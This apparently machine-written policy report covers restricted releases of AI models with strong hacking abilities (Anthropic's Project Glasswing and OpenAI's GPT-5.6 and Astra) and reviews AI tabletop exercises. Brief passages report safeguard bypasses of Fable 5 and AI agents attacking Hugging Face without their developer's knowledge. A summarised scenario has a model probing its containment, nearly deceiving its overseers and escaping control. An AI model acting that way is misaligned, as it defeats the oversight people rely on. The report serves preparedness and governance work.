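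Agencies can be briefed on a model without getting access to it, as happened to CISA. Anthropic had briefed the agency, but two weeks after the announcement CISA still could not use the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 21 April. The NSA was using it, and CAISI was reportedly testing it. It is unclear why CISA had to wait. The agency had lost more than a third of its staff, and its acting director had just told Congress that its resources were limited. CISA got access around June but did not get clear instructions for using the model, Defense One (2026) reported. Other federal technology officials had complained privately that the White House had not briefed them adequately on using it.

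Anthropic also briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May, a month after the announcement, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee received its briefing in mid-May.

### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic's access programme, Project Glasswing, began with eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model. They could use it to find flaws in their own programs and in open-source software, and to simulate attacks on their systems.

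Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens. $100 million would pay for at least 5,000 searches as expensive as the OpenBSD one. The company also gave $4 million to open-source organisations. In return, partners were to share what they learned with one another "to the extent they're able". Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and published one after 45.

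A handful of people in a private online forum got into the model on 7 April, the first day of the restricted release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which cited an anonymous source and documents it had seen. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking within a year, as in the earlier example, a group of 50 has a 64% chance of at least one leak in that time, and a group of 200 has a 98% chance. A developer that shares a model this widely should plan for some outsiders getting in.

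At the end of April, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, and the White House objected. An administration official confirmed this anonymously to Bloomberg (Lowenkron and Anderson, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*). The reported reason was that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve more companies without slowing the government's own use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). If the report is right, the government was competing with other recipients for the model while helping to decide who else could have it.

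The expansion came about five weeks later, on 2 June, and was twice as large. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, which the first group had mostly lacked. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

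Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model, and that it knew of no other developer that did. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. Fable blocked some high-risk requests and passed them to an older model, so the public did not get everything that Glasswing members had. But an organisation that joined on 2 June expecting months to prepare would have had only a week before the public got the safeguarded version, and only if it had already met Anthropic's security requirements.

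### Flaws found and flaws repaired

By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Nobody outside the programme has publicly checked the total, and Anthropic did not say in its update how many of the flaws partners had repaired.

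More information is available about Anthropic's own search of over 1,000 open-source projects. Six outside security firms working for Anthropic reviewed most of the findings that were checked. For the May figures below, Anthropic counted the candidates, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted the reports and patches. The November figures are from Anthropic's dashboard.

| Date in 2026 | Candidate flaws | Reported to maintainers | Known patches |
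|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws and learned of about three patches a day, so the number of reported flaws without a known patch grew from 1,499 to 4,458. False alarms and unannounced repairs probably don't explain most of the gap.

Anthropic estimated in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That figure is misleading if it covers only the flaws already patched, 75 of the 530 serious ones reported, because it would leave out slower repairs that could take months. Several maintainers told the company they were short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

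Outside checks also suggest that the flaws are less severe than the model rated them. In April, the hired reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of 198 flaws. By late May, however, they had examined 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical, and confirmed 91% as real but only 62% as high or critical.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, then compared the model's severity ratings with those of the software's maintainers. Among flaws with both ratings in Anthropic's public ledger, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers may understate flaws in their own work, but the gap is large. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, so he has some commercial interest in the subject, but others can repeat his comparison because it uses Anthropic's published data.

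He also found that Anthropic's records were inconsistent. Around the start of September, its dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while its ledger listed 202. Anthropic may have kept some repaired flaws out of the ledger until users could install the patch. But its separate lists of published advisories did not match the ledger either. The security expert Bruce Schneier had complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, after the May update, that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

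### Whether repairs outpaced the spread of the capability

Anthropic forecast on 2 June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. If maintainers kept patching three flaws a day and Anthropic reported no more, they would have repaired about a quarter of the 5,087 by June 2027. They would have to work roughly six times faster to repair them all by then.

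The period may also be too long. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical for hacking less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The companies measure capabilities differently, so the models may not be equal, but the timing suggests that at least one rival caught up quickly. The UK AI Security Institute had also expected comparable models soon, according to The Decoder.

Schneier's more basic objection is that Mythos Preview is no better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers could already do much of what Glasswing was meant to prepare for, and defenders never had a head start. Anthropic partly agrees that generally available models can find large numbers of flaws. But it claims that Mythos Preview has a bigger lead in exploiting them. Some independent evidence supports this, since Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the British institute's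 simulated cyberattacks. So the head start was probably real for exploiting flaws but much smaller for finding them.

Repairs went fastest where the organisation that had access to the model also controlled the code. Mozilla could fix its 271 flaws because it owns Firefox and pays engineers to work on it. Companies using Claude Security, a tool based on a public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes that speed largely to companies repairing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a disclosure process.

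A patch also protects only those who install it, and publishing one can help attackers work out what was wrong. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could produce working exploits for flaws that were public but not yet widely patched. Once attackers have such a model, a hospital that waits a month to update could be in more danger after the patch comes out than before. CyberScoop reported that three security organisations, including the Cloud Security Alliance, had concluded that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

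The restricted release therefore helped large software makers a lot, as well as any of their customers who installed the updates, but it did not give open-source maintainers enough time. It may still have been better than an immediate public release, which would have left maintainers with the same backlog while attackers also had access to the model.

### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to defenders first because the US government asked it to. The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

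OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about the request on 24 June and called a limited release the best way to get the model out widely as soon as possible, The Information reported. He said the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Two days later, about 20 organisations received the model. OpenAI did not name them or say what kinds of organisations they were, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

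The parties describe the government's role differently. Altman spoke of approval, but OpenAI wrote publicly only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July reported that, when the limit ended, a White House official said no permission was "required or granted" and release decisions belonged to the companies. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary. But the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models two weeks before, so OpenAI had good reason to agree. A hospital that wanted the model would not have known whom to ask, because OpenAI and the government could each refer it to the other.

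OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after a 13-day preview. The preview was a day shorter than Anthropic's average time for patching a single serious flaw, so it can have given defenders only a small head start. It was more useful as extra time for testing. According to Cybersecurity Dive, OpenAI objected to restricted previews even while running one, saying that they kept the best tools from "cyber defenders, and global partners who need them", among others.

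OpenAI restricted particular functions of GPT-6 Astra and released the rest of the model more widely. When it classified the model as Critical in September, it said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, Axios reported. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests. Anthropic had already done something similar with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Ordinary users don't have to wait under this arrangement, but everyone else's safety depends on the model's refusals, which outsiders can sometimes get around, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. Fewer people can try to do this when the model stays on the developer's servers and has only 50 customers.

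| Release | Who chose the recipients | Known criteria | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first group (about 50) | Anthropic | They build or maintain critical software | Eight weeks before the second group joined |
| Mythos Preview, second group (about 150) | Anthropic, after working with the US government | An attack on their code could be catastrophic, and they meet security requirements | One week before Fable 5 |
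| GPT-5.6 (about 20) | OpenAI, with government approval by Altman's account | "Trusted partners" | 13 days |
| Astra's full cyber functions (a small group) | OpenAI | They are testers | Began in September 2026 |
| Anthropic's Specialized Access | Anthropic, with the US government | The nature of their work, their identity, their security and whom they serve | Began in October 2026; Anthropic can withdraw access |

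### Who was left out

All eleven outside launch partners were American, but their software is used worldwide, so a repair to Windows or Linux protects users everywhere. Anthropic used the same reasoning to choose the second group. It estimated that a major attack on most of the new members could affect more than 100 million people.

The reasoning applies to small firms that use popular software and update it promptly. It applies much less to a regional hospital with a custom records system, or a water company with old industrial controls whose maker was not in the programme. Anthropic thought that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. After the June expansion, Glasswing had about 200 members, at most one in a thousand of those Anthropic thought would need the tools.

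Open-source maintainers could apply for access through a separate programme, but they needed time more than access. Donations came to $4 million, compared with $100 million in credits, and credits cannot pay a volunteer to take a week off work. Maintainers can use the model to write patches, but they still have to check the results. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used data-transfer program, received five findings from Mythos. According to Garrity, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real security flaw.

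In August, Anthropic created a $35 million fund, again in credits, to help open-source developers fix flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Paying people to review and repair code would probably have reduced the backlog more than offering the model again.

Foreign defenders had the least secure access. The June expansion admitted some of them, but ten days later the government's order cut foreigners off from Mythos 5. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company can refuse organisations in places where someone could force them to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These precautions are sensible, but applicants can do little about the country they are in.

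### Commercial advantage

Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Some wanted to protect their own systems, but security companies also had a commercial reason to seek access. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell protection against hackers, could use the model while many of their competitors could not. Even if the model did not improve their products, being chosen by Anthropic might impress customers.

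Companies chosen for early access could plausibly gain sales from it, though no published study has measured whether they have. This concern is stronger, and the case for early access weaker, when a company uses the model to sell a service that competitors cannot match. When a company uses the model to repair its own software, its customers benefit, and it would be unfair to those customers to delay the repair until competitors had access.

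Under Anthropic's October rules, approved organisations can use the model on their own code but must apply again before using it to work for customers. The company was accepting applications for services in which the organisation's own staff operate the model, but not yet for products that customers operate themselves. These rules limit the advantage but don't remove it, because only organisations that Anthropic has already approved can apply to sell a service.

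Restricted release also benefits the developer. Glasswing let Anthropic earn money from a model it considered too dangerous to sell openly, and Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move". A company could therefore be tempted to exaggerate the danger or favour its best customers. The Firefox results and the British tests make it unlikely that Anthropic made up the capability, but they don't show how it ranked the organisations that wanted the model.

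### What the announcement told rivals

Every other developer learned from the public announcement that a model could exploit flaws at this level. Carlini and colleagues also explained that Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for hacking, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A rival could conclude that it needed no secret technique and would probably reach the same ability by improving its own models. It could also learn how to test for the ability, since the post describes the prompts and the method of dividing up files.

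The announcement probably did not speed up the leading rivals by much, because they were already trying to build better coding models, which have a large market. Google and Microsoft, which develop competing models, were also launch partners and could use Mythos Preview directly. Smaller developers and criminals may have learned more. They could try the same search method with public models, and so could the many organisations that began checking their own code after the announcement.

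Anthropic could have given the model to its partners without announcing it publicly. But with more than 50 organisations and several governments involved, the secret might have leaked, and smaller companies would have had no reason to prepare. Anthropic could also have announced the danger first and published the search method later. That would have helped attackers less, but it would have made the company's claims even harder to check.

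### Five questions for a public access policy

Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, published a proposal for governing such releases, called "Responsible Advanced Access". The proposal compares the present with the early years of vulnerability disclosure, when researchers and software makers had no agreed rules. It argues that the rules for early access should be public even though the flaws must stay secret. The first Glasswing group mostly lacked communications companies. All four authors work for the cable company Comcast, which could want early access itself, but that interest doesn't make their five questions less useful.

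| Question | Aspen Digital's proposal | What happened with Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible? | Organisations whose disruption would harm the public, or that are well placed to find flaws, under published criteria | Anthropic gave only a general description in April. By October it had an application portal and a list of reasons for refusal. |
| What must participants do? | Handle the model securely, test in a structured way and share lessons promptly | Members shared what they could. Anthropic required security controls for the second group and published detailed ones in October. |
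| How does access expand? | In phases, so that repairs can begin before the capability spreads | Access went from 50 to 200 organisations, without a published schedule. |
| Who coordinates? | An existing public-private body, such as a council for each industry | Anthropic coordinated, while several government offices negotiated with it. |
| Who sets the rules? | Clear terms set out what counts as misuse and what the consequences are | Anthropic set them and can narrow or withdraw access. |

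By October, Anthropic had good answers to the first two questions. An organisation could find out how to apply and what security it needed, and Anthropic aimed to reply within seven business days. But this was six months after the first group received the model. If Anthropic had published the criteria in April, a water company could have started meeting them while it waited.

Anthropic expanded access in phases, as Aspen Digital recommends, but did not tie the phases to repairs. When it admitted the second group, maintainers had patched only 6% of the open-source flaws it had reported. A better policy might base each expansion on how quickly people are handling existing reports. It would need an exception for organisations that mostly repair their own code, because making them wait would not help volunteers who maintain other code.

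Coordination was the weakest point. CISA would have been an obvious choice to coordinate with critical infrastructure, but it lacked the model for about two months. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body combining companies and government might eventually run such projects. That body could identify which industries were missing and would have less reason than a developer to favour paying customers. But it would need enough technical staff to overrule a developer's choices, or it would approve whatever list it received.

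Early access also creates costs for everyone involved, according to Aspen Digital. Developers have to supervise the users, and infrastructure operators have to make repairs sooner than they had budgeted for. Aspen Digital suggests public funding, which governments have sometimes provided for large-scale repairs after software flaws. For open-source software, the money would do the most good if it paid for reviewers and maintainers, because they are the ones who cannot keep up.

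## Exercises that rehearse a warning

Organisations can rehearse to find problems like CISA's long wait for access to Mythos Preview in advance. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through together what they would do as a fictional emergency unfolds. Nobody touches a live computer system, so the exercise can take as little as half a day.

The organisers decide what they want to test and write the scenario. They put the background in a booklet, usually called a situation manual, and hold back the later events. A facilitator then releases those events one at a time in short messages called injects. The players decide how to respond to each inject using only the information they have so far, and someone records what they chose and why. Afterwards, the players review what went wrong. The organisers then write an after-action report, which is most useful if it names who will fix each problem and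 by when.

In one possible exercise, the players run security for a power company. At 9:00 they learn that an unreleased model can break into the controllers they use. At 9:30 the facilitator tells them the manufacturer has no patch, and at 10:00 a reporter calls to ask whether the grid is safe. The players have to decide whether to disconnect the controllers, who can approve that, and what they can tell the reporter without revealing the confidential warning. They may discover that the only person who can approve a shutdown is on holiday and has no deputy.

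A company can start from an existing template. CISA (2024) offers financial firms a 16-page situation manual with blanks for the organisation's name, the exercise's title and the date.

Players can represent their own organisations or take somebody else's role. Officials who play themselves find out whether they have the right phone numbers. Playing someone else is better for studying decisions made by people who are rarely available to take part, such as a president's senior advisers.

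Organisers limit what information gets out of an exercise partly by restricting who can attend. FS-ISAC, an association through which financial firms share information about threats, opened its October 2024 exercise only to members' staff. FS-ISAC (2024) advertised a half-day scenario in which attackers used fake media and trading algorithms to destroy confidence in banks and set off runs on them. Organisers can also put a TLP label on the material or forbid participants from revealing who said what.

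Some organisers publish little about what they learned. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025) describes a session that the advocacy group held with emergency services and federal officials in Virginia. The group's director said afterwards that "the threat from AI is outpacing our preparedness". The announcement does not identify any plan that failed or any agency that lacked something it needed.

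Secrecy makes it easier to be candid, since a bank is unlikely to admit in public that it could not restore its payment system. But secrecy also prevents other banks from learning from the admission, and outsiders from checking whether anyone fixed the problem. A reasonable compromise is to publish the scenario and the general lessons while withholding names and specific weaknesses.

### The US exercises of 2024

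On 13 June 2024, CISA held what it called the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts took part in the four-hour session at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, according to CISA. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the agency's partnership with industry, led it. The planners worked under TLP:AMBER, but CISA later published the scenario.

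The companies included Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and several firms that specialise in securing AI. CyberScoop (2024) reported that the FBI, the NSA, and the defence and justice departments also took part, and that the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed. Anthropic and Google are not on CISA's list of participants, but the list ends with unnamed "other leading technology firms".

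In the scenario, attackers compromised a system that relied on AI, and the incident developed in several stages. The players worked through what they would tell one another and how their organisations would respond. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* gives four objectives:

- explore what information organisations could share about such an incident
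- examine how companies would respond to it
- find weaknesses in the response plans of industry and government
- assess what each side needs from the other.

This was a lot for one session. If 50 people had shared the four hours equally, each would have spoken for less than five minutes.

CISA held a second exercise later that year to test a draft of its playbook, a guide to working together on AI security incidents. The players included operators of critical infrastructure that were introducing AI into their systems. CISA said about 150 specialists took part in the two exercises, so the second was probably about twice as large as the first. Testing the draft on people who had to use it was a good idea, because they could find instructions that made no sense in a power plant or a bank. Cisco, which took part, wrote that the process had made the guide practical.

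CISA published the finished AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025. It explains how companies can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and what CISA may do with that information. The second explanation is useful because a company's lawyers will want to know where a report goes before they let anyone send it.

Both exercises rehearsed security incidents, in which something has already gone wrong and the victim wants help, rather than the discovery of a dangerous capability before a model's release. A developer that finds such a capability in its own unreleased model has no intruder to remove and may want to protect its launch. It has to decide whether to tell anyone at all, a decision the 2024 players did not face. The playbook would also be of little use to a developer with the virus finding, because when a model is too good at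 teaching laboratory technique, no incident has occurred and there may be no security flaw.

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 also differed from the scenario. Participants in CISA's exercise had rehearsed an attack on an AI system, but at Hugging Face, AI agents carried out the attack without their developer's knowledge.

One participant in the June exercise, josephtlucas, praised CISA in *Thoughts* for running it and wanted more like it, but objected that the organisers had framed the problem too broadly as "information sharing", because what an organisation can usefully share depends on who is asking and what they lack. The participant suspected that organisations might hold back mainly because they believe they would lose more than they gained by sharing, rather than because they lack channels for it.

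The exercise also divided organizations into public and private, which the participant thought hid important differences. A company might speak more freely to the Defense Department than to the Justice Department, which can prosecute it. In a large group, a company's customers, suppliers and competitors might also be listening. The participant therefore wanted more detailed rules on who receives what information and what to remove before sharing it, instead of one protocol for all members.

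These criticisms apply even more strongly to capability warnings. A company under attack gains something by asking for help, but a developer that reports a dangerous capability may gain nothing and have its launch delayed. Kolt and colleagues propose giving governments and rivals different information, which is one answer to the demand for more detailed rules.

The participant also doubted that AI incidents were very different from other cybersecurity incidents, and expected existing procedures in fields such as health and finance to adapt, even to a faster pace. That seems right for an attack on a hospital's AI software, but it is less convincing for unreleased models. A procedure for reporting software flaws already existed when Anthropic began using Mythos Preview to find them, and volunteers still could not keep up. Hersman argued that biology hardly had a procedure to adapt.

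### RAND's Viral Uplift exercise

RAND, an American research organisation, has studied a biological emergency in more depth. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with a total of 119 senior government officials, analysts and subject experts.

Viral Uplift belongs to a series of exercises in which participants play members of the Principals Committee, the group of cabinet members and other senior officials who advise the US president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. According to RAND, the players work out what the crisis means, discuss options prepared by their fictional staffs, and agree on a recommendation to the president.

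The players learned that somebody had accidentally released a virus designed with AI, causing a global pandemic. Several governments and other groups were racing to acquire similar weapons. The players' recommendations depended on how they settled four disagreements, which would also affect how officials handled a capability warning.

| What the players disagreed about | How it could affect a capability warning |
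|---|---|
| Whether AI makes existing biological threats somewhat worse or changes them completely | If AI mostly helps people who already have the skills, officials can concentrate on known groups. If it creates new attackers, they have to prepare for people they have never heard of. |
| Whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them | Restricting models requires telling other developers. Pursuing attackers requires telling intelligence agencies and the police. |
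| What would justify escalation, and what would deter an enemy | Officials may want to know about foreign programmes before deciding whether to tell other governments. |
| How much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security | This affects how long officials would ask a developer to delay a release. |

The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, meaning detection of a dangerous outbreak or threat rather than a developer's notice about its model. They also wanted the government to monitor the spread of these capabilities and do more intelligence and counterintelligence work. Shenk and colleagues suggested playbooks for using such tools in a crisis.

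The scenario probably influenced the order of these priorities. It begins after the last moment at which a pre-release warning could have helped, and people who have just spent hours dealing with a fictional pandemic are likely to wish they had detected it sooner. If the story had begun six months earlier with a developer's test result, they might have put more weight on telling DNA companies or delaying the model.

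Repeating the scenario ten times still gives better evidence than impressions from a single session. If one group splits over whether to restrict models, the cause may be a few strong-willed members, but similar splits across ten groups suggest that the question is hard. RAND has done this with other scenarios too. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) was the first report published in the series, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarised four runs of another scenario. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the centre responsible has run hundreds of simulations.

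Richard Girven, one of the Viral Uplift researchers, described the goal as preparedness rather than prediction, and called the sessions a "growing empirical base" for understanding how people reason about AI policy. The sessions are good evidence of what officials find confusing, but weaker evidence of what a real cabinet would do, because its members would have other crises to deal with, voters to answer to and more than a few hours to think.

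### A scenario that begins inside a developer

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is a better starting point for rehearsing a capability warning. It uses three scenarios to examine whether the US government could detect and respond to an AI emergency. In one, a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful model. In another, users get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The remaining scenario starts with a company testing an unreleased model.

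The company's previous model made its AI research two to three times faster, and the new one makes it about ten times faster. Tests show that the new model can find flaws in the software that contains it and is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably. Safety staff fear that it could soon copy itself to an outside data centre. The company's leaders are unsure whether their safeguards are good enough, but they expect a less careful rival to overtake them if they wait. They use the model for AI research and eventually lose control of it.

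Some employees of AI developers who expect a dangerous capability to cause harm could warn the government, but they don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues recommended hotlines staffed by people who understand AI, regular government interviews with developers' employees, and auditors who work inside the companies. They also wanted the government to hold regular drills and decide in advance which events would activate an emergency plan.

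They presented the scenarios as plausible, without claiming they were likely, and the loss of control depends on several disputed assumptions about how AI will develop. But an exercise could stop well before that point, because the tests, the fear of a rival and the employees with no number to call would provide enough material for an afternoon. The employees' problem is still realistic. In November 2026, people who knew about internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI took similar worries to Axios.

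A government channel for such warnings may be coming. At its first meeting in October 2026, the White House task force on AI promised a procedure for AI labs to give the government early information and warnings about security breaches, hacking and models that escape control, according to the Korean reporter 오 in *G7 재무 "AI의 금융망 공격에 대비해 합동 모의훈련 실시" 합의*. A rehearsal would show whether the procedure works before anyone has to rely on it. The announcement's examples are all things that have already gone wrong, so a rehearsal would also show whether the procedure covers a worrying test result.

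### Allies, rivals and banks

Other exercises have looked at whom to trust with a warning. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a cyber misuse exercise in which European participants had to respond to the spread of a highly capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. They disagreed about whether to share information about threats only within a small group of trusted countries or widely, even with potential adversaries. To protect critical systems, some proposed restricting access to the model, and others proposed simulating attacks on those systems.

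Once anyone can download a model, a government cannot restrict it by asking the developer to withdraw it, and secrecy about the model offers much less protection. The participants wanted governments to gather evidence about AI capabilities in advance, which is easier while the developer has the only copy.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, held an exercise on AI and biology at the 2025 Munich Security Conference for senior people from governments, industry, universities and think tanks. NTI (2025) praised Anthropic for trying to reduce biological risks but warned that other companies might be less responsible and that the Biological Weapons Convention was not agile enough. In spring 2025, the Canadian think tank CIGI and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister, held a day of scenarios on AI and national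 security. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urged governments to act immediately but described its findings as preliminary.

The most extensive record of evidence about competition comes from a game called Intelligence Rising. Facilitators had run it 43 times over four years, and Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on their experience to report that races to develop AI were destabilising and that corporate and national interests were hard to align. This matches what happened between Anthropic and the US government in 2026. However, a game's designers decide what counts as winning, so a race between players may partly reflect the rules.

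Banks are the most likely to rehearse next. In October 2026, G7 finance leaders agreed to hold tabletop exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks. Finance ministries and central banks will take part, and private banks may join some of them, according to The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks*. A Japanese official said governments would use the results to test existing procedures and revise their manuals.

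The scenarios might include an attack that AI makes more powerful and an attack on infrastructure that AI depends on. LB.ua's *Економіки G7 планують моделювати атаки за допомогою ШІ на банки* (2026) cites a Financial Times report in which a person familiar with the talks compared the plan to testing pilots in a flight simulator. According to an International Monetary Fund figure in the same article, attackers exploited a flaw before it became public or on the same day in more than 70% of cases in 2026, compared with about 20% in 2018. A scenario that gave banks a week between the announcement of a flaw and the first attack would therefore be unrealistic for most current cases.

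| Exercise | Scenario | Participants | Confidentiality | Published output | Observed change in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, June 2024 | Attackers compromise an AI system | More than 50 experts from companies and agencies | Invited participants; TLP:AMBER planning | Scenario and participants' names | Led to a draft playbook |
| CISA, second exercise, 2024 | An AI security incident, used to test the draft | AI companies and infrastructure operators | Invited participants | Scenario and finished playbook | CISA adopted a procedure for sharing |
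| FS-ISAC, October 2024 | False information causes bank runs | Members' staff | Members only | Invitation | None reported |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 43 games | Possible AI futures | Players over four years | Lessons combined across games | Research paper | None reported |
| Center for AI Policy, January 2025 | AI disrupts emergency services | Emergency services, federal officials and AI experts | Findings withheld | Press release | None reported |
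| NTI, 2025 | AI and biological risk | Senior international figures | Invited participants | Report | None reported |
| CIGI and the Privy Council Office, spring 2025 | Threats to security from future AI | Convened by a think tank and a government office | Unclear | Preliminary findings | None reported |
| Smith and colleagues, four runs | A national crisis involving advanced AI | People playing the president's senior advisers | Unclear | After-action report | None reported |
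| Shenk and colleagues, ten runs | An AI-designed virus causes a pandemic | 119 officials, analysts and experts | Public summary gives only their professions | After-action report | Recommendations only |
| RAND, Europe | Cyber misuse, then the spread of an open-weight model | European participants | Unclear | Summary of lessons | Recommendations only |
| G7, agreed October 2026 | AI-driven attacks on finance | Finance ministries and central banks, perhaps banks | Financial authorities write the scenarios | None yet | Governments plan to revise manuals |

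CISA's exercises have the clearest result, a playbook, but a company might not follow it during a real incident. The agency has also shrunk since the exercises, so some of the officials who practised using the playbook have probably left.

### What an exercise can and cannot show

Exercises are good for finding missing contacts and unclear authority because a single failure proves the problem exists. If the health department's representative cannot say who would receive a warning at the weekend, the department needs to appoint somebody. If two agencies each believe the other will tell the hospitals, one of them needs to be given the job. In an exercise held before GPT-5.6's restricted release, a player representing a hospital might have discovered within ten minutes that it was unclear whom to ask for access.

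Success in an exercise proves much less. The players have set the day aside, know that something will happen, and are sitting near the people they need to call. They also tend to get clear information, whereas officials at the April 2026 bank meeting about Mythos cited no specific threat, according to Outlook Business' *US Authorities Urge Wall Street Banks to Test Anthropic Mythos AI*. A player who reacts well to "this model can break into your payment system" might do nothing about a general request to be careful.

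Exercises are worst at predicting how rivals would behave with real revenue at stake. In a fictional scenario, a security chief can agree to warn a competitor without losing a customer. The presence of regulators also gives every company a reason to look responsible. The participants may not be the people who would make the real decision. OpenAI's head of security spoke for the company when CISA announced its 2024 exercise, but someone more senior would normally decide what to do about a dangerous model.

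Organisers can reduce these problems by inviting people who control launches, giving players vague or conflicting evidence, and letting players gain by staying silent. They can also repeat the exercise after a few months to measure improvement, for example by checking whether the health department finds the right official in 20 minutes when it first needed six hours.

### An exercise with two developers and a government

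The virus finding would make a good test of a pre-release warning. The following outline uses invented figures. Staff from developers would play fictional companies so that nobody had to reveal actual products or release dates.

Company A has just found that its unreleased model helps novices with the difficult laboratory step. It plans to launch the model in 21 days and expects $300 million in sales in the first three months. Company B will launch a similar model in 25 days and has not tested it for this ability. Each company has four players: an executive in charge of the launch, a safety researcher, a lawyer and a salesperson. The government's four players represent a testing centre, the health department, the White House and an intelligence agency.

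The teams sit in separate rooms and can communicate only by message or telephone, through a facilitator who records each exchange. An independent competition lawyer checks messages between the companies. The intelligence officer has a card stating that a known group has repeatedly failed at exactly this laboratory step, but does not know about Company A's trial, and neither fact alone looks like an emergency.

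| Day in the scenario | New information | Who receives it | What the organisers watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Twelve of 20 novices succeed with the model, and three of 20 without it | Company A | Whether it warns anyone, and how much it tells them |
| 4 | A large customer will sign with whichever company launches first | Both companies, separately | Whether A delays or withdraws a warning, or B brings its launch forward |
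| 8 | In a second trial, nine of 20 succeed with the model and four of 20 without it | Company A | Whether A passes on the weaker result, and how the government interprets it |
| 12 | A reporter asks whether a company is hiding a biological risk | The government | Whether officials tell B or the DNA companies before the news breaks |
| 18 | The model is ready to ship | Company B | Whether B tests it for the ability before launching |

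The second trial is meant to mislead. A gap of nine successes to four would arise by chance about one time in six, so Company A's salesperson can argue that the danger has gone away. But the two trials together give 21 successes out of 40 with the model and seven out of 40 without it, a gap that would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. A government team with good technical staff should notice this if it has received both results.

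Four measurements would show whether the warning worked:

- the number of days until someone outside Company A with the power to act knew about the finding
- whether the intelligence officer's information ever reached someone who had seen the trial
- whether Company B tested its model before launching it
- how many people knew about the finding by the end.

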